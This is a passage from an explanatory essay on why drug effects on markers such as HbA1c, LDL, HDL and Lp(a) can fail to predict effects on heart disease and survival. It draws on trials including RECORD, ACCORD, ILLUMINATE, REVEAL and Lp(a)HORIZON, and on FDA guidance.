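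Such a trial was already under way. European regulators had asked for a long-term study of rosiglitazone's effects on the heart when they authorized the drug in 2000, after initially rejecting it. The trial, called RECORD, assigned 4,447 patients either to rosiglitazone plus one older diabetes drug or to two older drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea.

*Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that, after an average of 5.5 years in the RECORD trial, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular hospitalization or death with rosiglitazone was 0.99, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.16. That broad measure hid an increase in heart failure. In RECORD's patient-level data, Wallach and colleagues counted 119 cases of heart failure among 2,226 patients on rosiglitazone and 61 among 2,232 others, or about one extra case for every 38 patients on the drug. Cardiovascular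 deaths were nearly equal, at 44 and 42.

RECORD did not settle whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attacks. The hazard ratio was 1.14, but the confidence interval ran from 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no effect and the 43 percent increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated. RECORD also compared rosiglitazone with a sulfonylurea combination, not a placebo. Gerstein and colleagues recall an older trial in which patients on a sulfonylurea had higher mortality, so a finding that rosiglitazone is no worse than that combination is weaker reassurance than the same finding against a placebo.

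Critics also objected to the conduct of RECORD, an open-label trial in which doctors' opinions of the drug could affect whom they sent to the hospital and which events they reported. The Duke Clinical Research Institute reviewed the trial's data again at the FDA's request, and *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the review confirmed the original findings. Such a review can correct the classification of recorded events but cannot fully make up for unrecorded ones.

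*Thiazolidinediones* recounts that an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk. The FDA then gave the drug a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. In 2010, Europe suspended sales, while the United States only restricted them. For a time, American patients could get the drug only from specialty mail-order pharmacies. The FDA lifted those restrictions in 2013, after the new review of RECORD, but by then few American doctors were prescribing the drug.

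### What the patient records showed

In 2013, GlaxoSmithKline began to let outside researchers analyze individual patients' records. Wallach and colleagues obtained the records of 21,156 patients from 33 trials, not counting RECORD. Earlier meta-analyses had included 29 of these trials, using the company's summaries. The researchers found more heart attacks in the records than in the summaries for 26 of the 29 trials, and fewer cardiovascular deaths for five.

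The table compares their main results with the two earlier sources. The figures in parentheses are 95 percent intervals, and the RECORD figure for heart attacks is a hazard ratio.

| Outcome | 2007 meta-analysis | RECORD | 2020 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Not analyzed | 119 cases against 61 | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) |
| Heart attack | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
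| Cardiovascular death | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) | 44 deaths against 42 | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) |

The increase in heart failure is well established. It appears in the pooled trials and in RECORD, and Wallach and colleagues found it with every statistical method they tried. It also has a plausible cause, since drugs of this class make patients retain fluid, which gives the heart more blood to pump.

Researchers still dispute whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. Wallach and colleagues' odds ratios ranged from 1.07 to 1.30, depending on the method and choice of trials, and most of the confidence intervals included 1. When they added 103 trials for which they had only summaries, the main estimate fell to 1.09. The higher figures may be preferable because the patient records contained heart attacks that the summaries had missed, but later trials may also have enrolled healthier patients once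 doctors knew about the concern.

No randomized evidence has shown that rosiglitazone raises overall mortality. Wallach and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of observational studies that found more deaths on rosiglitazone than on pioglitazone, a related drug, but in those studies doctors chose which drug each patient received.

A drug's effect on glucose is a poor guide to its effect on the heart. Pioglitazone is in the same class as rosiglitazone and also lowers glucose, but in the placebo-controlled trial PROACTIVE, it reduced the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and death by 16 percent. The evidence for this benefit is limited because it was a secondary result and the trial's main outcome fell just short of statistical significance. Pioglitazone can also cause heart failure.

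### ACCORD tested a very low target

The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes trial (ACCORD) addressed the second question by comparing two HbA1c targets. Doctors could choose among the available drugs, including rosiglitazone. The trial enrolled 10,251 people in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 62 and a median HbA1c of 8.1 percent. All had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it, and 35 percent had already had an event such as a heart attack.

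Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0 percent in the intensive group and between 7.0 and 7.9 percent in the standard group. Within a year, the median had stabilized at 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group. If the observational studies had correctly predicted the effect of treatment, this 1.1-point gap would have meant roughly 13 percent fewer deaths in the intensive group.

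In the intensive group, 257 patients died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio was 1.22, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.46. Gerstein and colleagues calculated that intensive treatment caused one extra death for every 95 patients treated for 3.5 years. In February 2008, on the advice of the trial's independent monitoring committee, the investigators ended the intensive treatment 17 months early and moved those patients to the standard target.

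The trial's main outcome would not have revealed this harm, because it combined cardiovascular deaths with nonfatal heart attacks and nonfatal strokes. This combined outcome occurred slightly less often under intensive treatment, in 352 patients compared with 371 in the other group. Nonfatal heart attacks fell by 24 percent, but cardiovascular deaths rose by 35 percent. The investigators could see the rise because they also counted deaths separately.

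### Other trials of intensive treatment

Two other large trials tested low glucose targets at about the same time. ADVANCE was an international trial, and VADT was a smaller trial of US veterans. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* gives these comparisons, with the figure for intensive treatment first in each pair:

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
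| Median HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| Median HbA1c at the end | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Change in deaths from any cause | 22% more | 7% fewer (not significant) | 6.5% more (not significant) |
| Patients with severe low blood sugar | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 21.1% and 9.9% |

In ADVANCE, intensive treatment lowered median HbA1c to 6.4 percent, the same level as in ACCORD, but did not increase deaths. This is evidence against the idea that this level is itself lethal. But patients in ADVANCE started much closer to it, so their median fell by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.7 in ACCORD. Their treatment also caused far fewer episodes of severe low blood sugar.

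The United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS) had more favorable results. It enrolled newly diagnosed patients with an average age of 53. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* reports that intensive treatment with insulin or a sulfonylurea reduced microvascular complications during the trial, but that its effect on cardiovascular disease was small and could have been due to chance. Researchers kept following the patients after the trial ended, and *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* reports that over this longer period, those originally given intensive treatment also had significantly fewer large-vessel complications.

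In one part of UKPDS, intensive treatment with metformin reduced deaths from any cause by 36 percent in overweight patients, according to *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications* (2023). Other ways of lowering glucose did not have as large an effect, so metformin may also protect patients in some other way.

Intensive treatment reduced damage to small vessels in all four trials, which supports HbA1c as a surrogate for that damage, but the trials do not support it as a surrogate for survival. Lower glucose may prevent some heart attacks if treatment starts early and continues for many years. For older patients with long-standing diabetes and damaged arteries, nobody has shown that a near-normal target saves lives within the first few years, and in ACCORD it increased deaths.

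### Why did more patients die in ACCORD?

Low blood sugar was the obvious possible cause of the excess deaths in ACCORD. It can cause confusion and loss of consciousness, and it may strain the heart. Each year, 3.1 percent of patients under intensive treatment had an episode that needed medical assistance, compared with 1.0 percent under standard treatment. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* (2026), a review, still links the trial's excess deaths to low blood sugar.

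The direct evidence that low blood sugar caused the extra deaths in ACCORD is weak. The committee that reviewed the causes of death judged that it had probably played a part in only one death in each group. The committee may have missed some, because low blood sugar is hard to identify as the cause when a person dies alone at home. But *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* reports that among ACCORD patients who had severe low blood sugar, those in the standard group died at a higher rate than those in the intensive group. This isn't conclusive either, since patients who had a severe episode under milder treatment may have been frailer to begin with. In VADT, severe episodes were even more common than in ACCORD, without a clear rise in deaths, although the trial was too small to rule one out.

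Weight gain might also have explained the extra deaths. After three years, patients in the intensive group had gained an average of 3.5 kilograms, compared with 0.4 in the standard group. Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, adjusted the death rates for weight change, severe low blood sugar and many other factors. The hazard ratio for intensive treatment was then 1.25, hardly different from the original 1.22. If weight gain or severe low blood sugar had caused most of the extra deaths, the adjustment should have moved the ratio much closer to 1.

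Riddle and colleagues also found that, within the intensive group, each additional percentage point of average HbA1c went with a 66 percent higher risk of death. Intensive treatment seemed more dangerous than standard treatment only in patients whose average stayed above 7 percent. A rapid fall in glucose did not seem to explain the deaths. Intensively treated patients whose HbA1c dropped moderately or sharply in the first year died at about the same rate as patients in the standard group, while those whose HbA1c barely moved appeared to do worse.

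This suggests that doctors may have done harm by adding drug after drug in patients who did not respond. They changed drugs or doses 4.4 times a year on average in the intensive group, compared with 2.0 times in the standard group. But the patients who did not respond might have died sooner under either target. An HbA1c of 7.5 percent was on target in the standard group, but in the intensive group it meant that treatment had failed, perhaps because the patient was sicker or could not keep up with a demanding regimen. CAST had the same difficulty in reverse, since patients who responded well to the heart drugs were healthier anyway.

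Individual drugs are also hard to rule out as the cause. Gerstein and colleagues looked for a link between the deaths and particular drugs, including rosiglitazone, and found none that explained the difference in deaths. But doctors had chosen the drugs according to how each patient was doing, so the analysis could not isolate the drugs' effects. An unsuspected interaction between several drugs at high doses also remains possible.

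Chance may explain some of the excess deaths in ACCORD. The lower end of the confidence interval was 1.01, and the larger ADVANCE trial recorded slightly fewer deaths under intensive treatment. Even so, ACCORD is strong enough evidence to reject the assumption behind its design, that pushing glucose toward normal would protect these patients. The trial tested a whole strategy, including the target, drugs, doses and frequent adjustments, so it cannot show which part caused the harm.

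### The FDA asks for heart-safety trials

In December 2008, after the rosiglitazone controversy, the FDA issued new guidance for makers of diabetes drugs. Companies could still use HbA1c to show that a drug worked, but they also had to count major cardiovascular events. Before approval, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio of these events had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could require a further trial after approval.

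These limits determine how many events a company needs. For a drug that has no effect on the heart, and with equal groups, an 80 percent chance of meeting a limit L requires approximately

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln L)²

That gives about 91 events for a limit of 1.8 and about 456 for a limit of 1.3. The ACCORD investigators expected 2.9 percent of their standard group to have a major event each year. At that rate, a company would need to follow more than 5,000 patients for three years to collect 456 events.

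Companies ran these trials to show that their drugs did no harm, but some of the trials found an unexpected benefit. AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* reports that in 2015 one trial showed that SGLT2 inhibitors, then a new class of drugs, helped prevent heart failure. These drugs make the kidneys pass more glucose, salt and water into the urine.

The 2015 trial, EMPA-REG OUTCOME, tested the SGLT2 inhibitor empagliflozin in 7,020 people with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease. Over about three years, 5.7 percent of patients on the drug died, compared with 8.3 percent on placebo (hazard ratio 0.68). HbA1c was only about half a percentage point lower in the drug group at first, and the difference later shrank. In the observational studies that Gerstein and colleagues cite, HbA1c half a point lower was associated with about 6 percent fewer deaths. The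 trial found a 32 percent reduction, so most of the benefit must have come from something other than lower glucose.

A later trial, DAPA-HF, supports that conclusion. It tested dapagliflozin, another SGLT2 inhibitor, in people who already had heart failure, and the drug helped patients with and without diabetes. A regulator who looked only at HbA1c would have seen empagliflozin as a modest glucose-lowering drug and missed most of its value. HbA1c results also had not shown that rosiglitazone caused heart failure.

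### Current FDA guidance

The FDA no longer recommends a dedicated heart-safety trial for every new diabetes drug. In 2018, it asked an advisory panel whether the policy still made sense, and the panel split evenly on the central question, according to Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts*. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement. The agency's reason was that none of the completed trials had found an increase in ischemic events such as heart attacks, and some had found fewer cardiovascular events. This reason leaves out heart failure, the best-established harm of rosiglitazone, although the advisers had asked for safety data on more than blocked arteries.

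The replacement has no fixed limit like 1.8 or 1.3. In it, the FDA recommends that the final phase of trials before approval include at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two years. At least 600 patients should have established cardiovascular disease, and independent reviewers should check the cardiovascular events. In May 2026, the FDA still listed this document as a draft, and its recommendations are not binding.

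The argument for the change is that a large trial for every drug is expensive, and the trials after 2008 had not found another drug that caused heart attacks. But empagliflozin's maker discovered the drug's benefit in a trial it ran to satisfy the 2008 policy. Under the newer approach, companies still have a commercial reason to look for such benefits, because they can advertise a drug for preventing heart attacks only if they have shown that it does so. For example, tirzepatide was already on the market for lowering glucose when the FDA approved it in August 2026 for reducing cardiovascular risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, as Eli Lilly announced in *FDA approves Lilly's Mounjaro (tirzepatide) to reduce cardiovascular risk in adults* (2026).

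Lowering HbA1c is still enough for a drug to be approved for glucose control. In September 2026, the FDA approved a weekly insulin, efsitora, after trials in which it lowered HbA1c about as well as daily insulins (Campbell, 2026, *Weekly Insulin Efsitora Alfa (Onswik) Gains FDA approval for Type 2 Diabetes*). Patients can notice the benefit of fewer injections for themselves. In December, the agency approved a 25-milligram semaglutide tablet that lowered HbA1c by 1.8 points in a year, compared with 1.5 points for the 14-milligram tablet (Campbell, 2026, *FDA Approves Oral Semaglutide 25 mg (Ozempic pill) for Type 2 Diabetes*). The higher dose controls glucose slightly better, but a difference of 0.3 points in HbA1c does not show whether it will also prevent more heart attacks.

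## Why did some cholesterol drugs save lives and others not?

Empagliflozin prevented deaths and rosiglitazone caused heart failure, though both lower blood glucose. Cholesterol drugs have had an even wider range of results. Companies have tested so many of them in large trials that researchers can compare the effects of drugs that change the same marker in different ways.

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles, and doctors measure how much of it two kinds carry. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) delivers cholesterol to the body's tissues. Excess LDL lodges in artery walls and builds up plaques, which can rupture and cause a heart attack. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries cholesterol back to the liver. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so doctors long called it the "good" cholesterol.

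### Clofibrate prevented heart attacks, but more patients died

By 1965, researchers knew that people with high cholesterol had more heart disease, but not whether the cholesterol caused it. To find out, a group backed by the World Health Organization tested the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate in healthy men aged 30 to 59 in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague. The men came from the third of volunteers with the highest cholesterol. The investigators randomly assigned 5,331 of them to clofibrate and 5,296 to identical capsules of olive oil, and the men stayed in the trial for 5.3 years on average (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1978, *A co-operative trial in the primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease*).

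Clofibrate lowered cholesterol by about 9 percent. Judging from earlier studies that had followed untreated people, a difference of that size should go with about 20 percent less heart disease, and that is what the investigators found. But the drug prevented only nonfatal heart attacks, and deaths from other diseases rose:

| Outcome | Clofibrate | Olive oil |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfatal heart attacks | 131 | 174 |
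| Fatal heart attacks | 36 | 34 |
| Deaths from causes other than vascular disease and accidents | 77 | 47 |

Cholesterol therefore correctly predicted the drug's effect on heart attacks overall, but not its effect on survival. Fatal heart attacks were rare in these healthy men, at just over one per 1,000 men a year, so even a small added risk from the drug could cause more deaths than the drug prevented.

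The investigators never established why the extra men died. More men on clofibrate than in the control group had their gallbladders removed because of gallstones, and more died of liver, gallbladder or intestinal conditions (19 compared with 7). However, a third group, men with naturally low cholesterol, also died of these conditions more often than the controls, so the number of deaths in the control group may have been low by chance.

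*W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) reported that deaths were 25 percent higher in the clofibrate group after an average of 9.6 years, including the time after treatment ended. No single disease accounted for the excess. The excess also did not depend on how far a man's cholesterol had fallen, which counts against the idea that low cholesterol itself caused the deaths. By 13.2 years the gap had narrowed to 11 percent.

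### Lowering LDL by other routes

Clofibrate left doctors unsure whether lowering cholesterol could prolong life, but statins largely settled the question. Statins block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol, so the liver removes more LDL from the blood. In the LIPID trial, 9,014 patients with coronary disease took pravastatin or a placebo for an average of 6.1 years. *Preventing Mortality from Coronary Heart Disease with Pravastatin* reports that 6.4 percent of the patients on pravastatin died of coronary disease, compared with 8.3 percent on placebo. Deaths from any cause were also lower on pravastatin, at 11.0 percent compared with 14.1 percent.

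In 2010, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. For each fall of 39 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) in LDL cholesterol, major vascular events (mainly heart attacks, strokes and operations to reopen arteries) fell by 22 percent and deaths from any cause by 10 percent. If a drug lowers LDL by d mg/dL, the expected ratio of event rates is therefore

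ratio = 0.78^(d/39)

Statins also have effects unrelated to LDL, such as reducing inflammation, so the statin trials alone could not show that the fall in LDL produced the benefit. Trials of drugs that lower LDL in other ways were a better test.

Ezetimibe reduces the absorption of cholesterol from the gut. In IMPROVE-IT, 18,144 patients who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina took a statin with either ezetimibe or a placebo. Adding ezetimibe lowered LDL by 16 mg/dL more than the statin alone. The formula predicts that a drop of this size will reduce events by 10 percent. The observed reduction was 6 percent, with a confidence interval from 1 to 11 percent.

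PCSK9 inhibitors lower LDL in yet another way. They block PCSK9, a protein that makes liver cells destroy the receptors they use to capture LDL, so more receptors remain. The FOURIER trial tested the antibody evolocumab in 27,564 patients already taking statins. Median LDL fell from 92 to 30 mg/dL, and cardiovascular events fell by 15 percent. Another antibody, alirocumab, also reduced cardiovascular events by 15 percent in a trial of 18,924 patients.

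The formula predicts a reduction of about 30 percent for FOURIER, twice what the investigators found. One likely reason is that the median follow-up was only 2.2 years. In the statin trials, patients benefited about half as much in the first year of treatment as in later years. In FOURIER, the reduction in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths similarly grew from 16 percent in the first year to 25 percent afterward.

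Neither IMPROVE-IT nor FOURIER showed fewer deaths from any cause, so the evidence that lowering LDL saves lives comes mainly from statins. The evidence that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks is much broader. Kausik Ray, who has led several trials of lipid drugs, says in Campbell's *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (2026) that it has shown cardiovascular benefits through five pathways.

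### Drugs that raise HDL

According to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service for doctors, patients with low HDL have more coronary events even when statins have lowered their LDL. Raising HDL was therefore the obvious next step. Six large trials tested HDL-raising drugs, nearly always in patients already taking a statin.

| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL | LDL | Ratio of event rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
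| Niacin, AIM-HIGH | 3,414 | From 35 to 42 mg/dL | From 74 to 62 mg/dL | 1.02 (0.87 to 1.21) |
| Niacin, HPS2-THRIVE | 25,673 | 6 mg/dL higher | 10 mg/dL lower | 0.96 (0.90 to 1.03) |
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | Up 72% | Down 25% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | Up 31 to 40% | Little change | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | Up 133% | Down 31% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
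| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 30,449 | Up 104% | Down 18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

Niacin (vitamin B3) raises HDL at high doses. The AIM-HIGH investigators adjusted other drugs to keep LDL low in both groups, so that the trial would mainly test the effect of HDL. They stopped the trial after following patients for an average of three years because niacin was not helping. In HPS2-THRIVE, niacin also lowered LDL, which by itself would predict about 6 percent fewer events. The actual reduction was 4 percent, and uncertain, so there was no sign that raising HDL helped. Patients on niacin also had more serious infections and more new diabetes. In the niacin group, 6.2 percent of patients died, compared with 5.7 percent on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. The niacin tablets in this trial also contained laropiprant, a drug that reduces flushing, so the trial cannot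 show which of the two drugs caused the harm.

### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was the first of a class of drugs that block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. Blocking it raises HDL and lowers LDL, so the drug should have helped by either marker. In the ILLUMINATE trial, all patients took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. The investigators ended the trial in December 2006, after a median follow-up of only 550 days, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. In the final count, 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on atorvastatin alone (hazard ratio 1.58, confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19).

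Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg. It increased the hormone aldosterone and blood sodium, and lowered potassium. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* reports that torcetrapib stimulates such hormones independently of CETP. The drug also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP.

Higher blood pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Adler and colleagues estimate that a rise of 5.4 mm Hg should increase cardiovascular events by about 12 percent. The fall in LDL of about 20 mg/dL should have roughly cancelled out that increase, but events rose by 25 percent. Patients whose blood pressure rose more also had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010).

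Aldosterone may have done harm in other ways. Among patients on torcetrapib, those whose potassium fell more than the median had a higher risk of death, and aldosterone typically lowers potassium. But the investigators made this comparison after seeing the results, and they described the mechanism of the deaths as unknown. *Beyond Body Weight*, a recent review of drug development, attributes the deaths to side effects unrelated to CETP, which is plausible but not established by the evidence.

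*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects are an unlikely explanation for the extra deaths, because they would also have had to cancel the large benefits expected from higher HDL and lower LDL. But most of that benefit was expected from higher HDL. If raising HDL does not protect people, the side effects had much less to cancel. The objection is therefore better evidence against the idea that raising HDL protects people than against the side-effect explanation.

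American Medical News (January 2007) listed possible explanations for torcetrapib's failure. The drug or its whole class might be toxic, or blocking CETP might be an unsafe way to raise HDL. The HDL that the drug produced might be of poor quality, or raising HDL might not reduce risk at all. Later trials ruled out some of these. Dalcetrapib, evacetrapib and anacetrapib also block CETP but did not increase deaths, so the danger was probably specific to torcetrapib. Niacin raises HDL without blocking CETP and did not help patients either, so the lack of benefit was not limited to CETP inhibitors. Some functions of HDL may still protect arteries, and the amount of cholesterol inside the particles may be a poor measure of them.

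### Inherited genes as natural experiments

Researchers can test whether a marker causes disease without giving anyone a drug, using a method called Mendelian randomization. For LDL, they compare the rate of heart disease in people with and without a gene variant that lowers it. Each parent has two copies of almost every gene and passes one to a child more or less at random, so inheriting the variant resembles being in the treated group of a trial that starts at conception. Smoking, diet and illness later in life cannot change which variant a person inherited.

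For LDL, the genetic results agree with the drug trials. In one US study, 3.2 percent of 9,524 white participants carried a PCSK9 variant that lowered their LDL by 15 percent, or about 21 mg/dL. Their risk of coronary disease over 15 years was about half that of other participants. The formula from the statin trials would predict only a 13 percent reduction in risk, but carriers had lower LDL from birth, while patients in those trials took the drug for a few years. Variants in other genes that affect LDL also change the risk of heart disease in the expected direction.

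The same method gives a different result for HDL. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant in the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers had about 5.5 mg/dL more HDL cholesterol than non-carriers but similar levels of other lipids. If HDL protected them as much as population studies suggested, they should have had 13 percent fewer heart attacks. The researchers compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not, and found that carriers' odds of a heart attack were 0.99 times those of non-carriers (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). Low HDL often accompanies obesity, diabetes and high triglycerides (another blood fat), which may be why it predicts heart disease without causing much of it.

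This kind of evidence depends on the assumption that the variant affects the disease only through the marker in question. Variants in the CETP gene show how that assumption can fail. According to *Obicetrapib*, the idea for CETP inhibitors came from the 1990 discovery that people with an inherited lack of CETP had very high HDL, together with evidence that they had less coronary disease. Later studies linked two common variants that weaken CETP to fewer cardiovascular events and deaths. But *Unravelling HDL* notes that such variants lower LDL as well as raising HDL. The carriers' advantage may have come entirely from lower LDL, which developers at first regarded as a bonus.

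### Does anacetrapib fit this account?

Anacetrapib was the only CETP inhibitor in the table to reduce events. In REVEAL, 10.8 percent of patients taking it had a major coronary event over a median of 4.1 years, compared with 11.8 percent on placebo. The size of this benefit suggests that it did not come from raising HDL, even though the drug doubled HDL levels.

In population studies, each additional 1 mg/dL of HDL was associated with about a 2 percent lower risk of coronary disease. Anacetrapib raised HDL by 43 mg/dL, which should have cut events by more than half if higher HDL caused the lower risk. It also lowered non-HDL cholesterol, the cholesterol in LDL and similar particles, by 17 mg/dL. The statin formula predicts a 10 percent reduction in events from that drop, and events in the trial fell by 9 percent. *The importance of LDL-C lowering in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease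 prevention* likewise attributes the benefit to lower LDL. Merck, the manufacturer, decided not to seek approval for the drug, which also builds up in body fat and stays there for years.

Evacetrapib is harder to explain, because it lowered LDL by 31 percent in ACCELERATE without reducing events. Two features of the trial may account for this:

- **Measurement:** CETP inhibitors reduce the cholesterol inside each LDL particle more than they reduce the number of particles, and arteries seem to be damaged mainly by the particles. A cholesterol reading can therefore exaggerate the benefit of these drugs.
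- **Time:** Patients took evacetrapib for a median of 26 months. In REVEAL, the benefit emerged gradually and continued to grow after the trial's main phase.

The confidence interval for evacetrapib also includes the 9 percent reduction that anacetrapib achieved. ACCELERATE is therefore compatible with a small benefit from lower LDL, but it makes a large benefit from higher HDL very unlikely.

### Lipoprotein(a), a marker with strong genetic support

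In November 2026, researchers reported a result about lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), that neither population studies nor genetics had led them to expect. Lp(a) is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached. Inheritance determines about 90 percent of a person's level, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, and people who inherit high levels have more heart attacks. Lp(a) therefore looked like a cause of heart disease, based on the kind of genetic evidence that had counted against HDL.

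The Lp(a)HORIZON trial tested pelacarsen, a monthly injection that stops the liver from making the extra protein. The investigators enrolled patients who had high Lp(a) and had already had a heart attack, a stroke or symptoms of blocked leg arteries. Campbell's *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (2026) gives these results for 8,322 patients over a median of 4.7 years:

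| | Pelacarsen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Lp(a) at 12 months | 78.4% | 3.2% |
| Major cardiovascular events | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Deaths from any cause | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Stopped treatment early | 35.1% | 18.3% |

The hazard ratio for major events was 1.02, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.15, so the trial nearly rules out a reduction of more than 10 percent. Results were no better in patients with higher Lp(a) at the start. Nineteen patients on pelacarsen had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, compared with none on placebo. The trial's senior author, Steven Nissen, who had led the rosiglitazone meta-analysis, called the result unexpected.

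The investigators suggest that a few years of low Lp(a) may not help as much as a lifetime of it. Genetic evidence is limited in this way, because it comes from people whose marker has been low since birth, not from 60-year-olds with diseased arteries. But we can't assume that the short duration explains the result, because LDL drugs reduce events within a few years in similar patients. The investigators also point out that strict control of other risks may have left little for pelacarsen to improve. Most patients took a high-intensity statin, and their median LDL was only 65 mg/dL. Many patients also stopped taking pelacarsen, which would have reduced any measured benefit, though probably not enough to hide a large one.

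Trials of olpasiran, lepodisiran and muvalaplin, which lower Lp(a) by about 85 percent or more, are under way and could still show a benefit. The researchers still urge everyone to have their Lp(a) measured, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). A high reading can identify people who need lower LDL and blood pressure, even if nobody has shown that lowering Lp(a) itself helps them.

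### New LDL drugs that still await outcome trials

Regulators continue to approve drugs because they lower LDL. In July 2026, enlicitide became the first PCSK9 inhibitor in tablet form to win approval, after two trials in which it lowered LDL by 56 and 59 percent. No trial had yet shown its effect on heart attacks. Ray expects a 22 percent benefit for each 38 mg/dL fall in LDL. That expectation is well grounded, because enlicitide blocks the same protein as two antibodies that have already reduced cardiovascular events. But enlicitide is a different molecule from those antibodies and could have effects unrelated to its target, as torcetrapib did on aldosterone. Ray expects results in the first quarter of 2027 from ORION-4, an outcome trial of inclisiran, an injection that stops the liver from making PCSK9. The trial will be another test of whether patients benefit in proportion to the fall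 in LDL.

Obicetrapib belongs to the same class as torcetrapib, but its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma, presents it mainly as a drug for lowering LDL. In the ROSE2 trial, it lowered LDL by 43.5 percent in patients already taking a statin. The European Commission approved it in September 2026 but still requires the final results of the drug's outcome trial, PREVAIL, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia* (2026). The company originally expected those results around the end of 2026. If the benefit of these drugs comes from lowering LDL, obicetrapib should prevent more heart attacks than anacetrapib did over a similar period, because it lowers LDL further.

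## How can a treatment improve the marker and harm the patient?

Obicetrapib should prevent heart attacks if LDL causes them, if the drug does no other damage, and if it lowers LDL in patients who stand to benefit. The same conditions apply to any drug that doctors judge by a marker. If the marker doesn't cause the outcome, improving it may not help patients. A drug can kill patients if it harms them in another way or improves the marker in those who don't stand to benefit.

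These conditions are easier to follow in a diagram where each arrow means that one thing changes another. In the ideal case, which *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls perfect surrogacy, the drug's whole effect on survival passes through the marker:

drug → marker → survival

In 1996, the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets diagrammed four ways a marker can fail to predict a drug's effect on patients. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) adapts their figure. The marker may play no part in how the disease harms patients. The disease may do harm in several ways, while the drug blocks only the one that involves the marker. The drug may act on the disease without changing the marker. Or the drug may have effects unrelated to the disease.

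### A hidden cause of both the marker and the outcome

Suppose 1,000 people have survived a heart attack, and half of them have undetected scarring in the heart. Frequent extra heartbeats occur in 90 percent of the patients with scarring and 10 percent of the rest. The risk of death is 12 percent with scarring and 2 percent without it, whether or not the patient has extra beats.

| | Patients | Deaths |
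|---|---|---|
| Extra beats and scarring | 450 | 54 |
| Extra beats, no scarring | 50 | 1 |
| Scarring, no extra beats | 50 | 6 |
| Neither | 450 | 9 |

A doctor who knows nothing about the scarring sees that 11 percent of patients with extra beats die (55 of 500), compared with 3 percent of the others (15 of 500). That is almost the fourfold difference that impressed cardiologists before CAST. But the arrows run like this:

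drug → extra beats ← scarring → death

The arrows form no path from the drug to death, so if a harmless drug removes every extra beat, 70 of the 1,000 patients (7 percent) still die. A doctor who expected everyone's risk to fall to 3 percent would predict 30 deaths.

Random assignment does not prevent this mistake. A randomized trial can correctly show that the drug removes extra beats, but because only the drug is assigned at random, a comparison between patients with and without extra beats still reflects the scarring.

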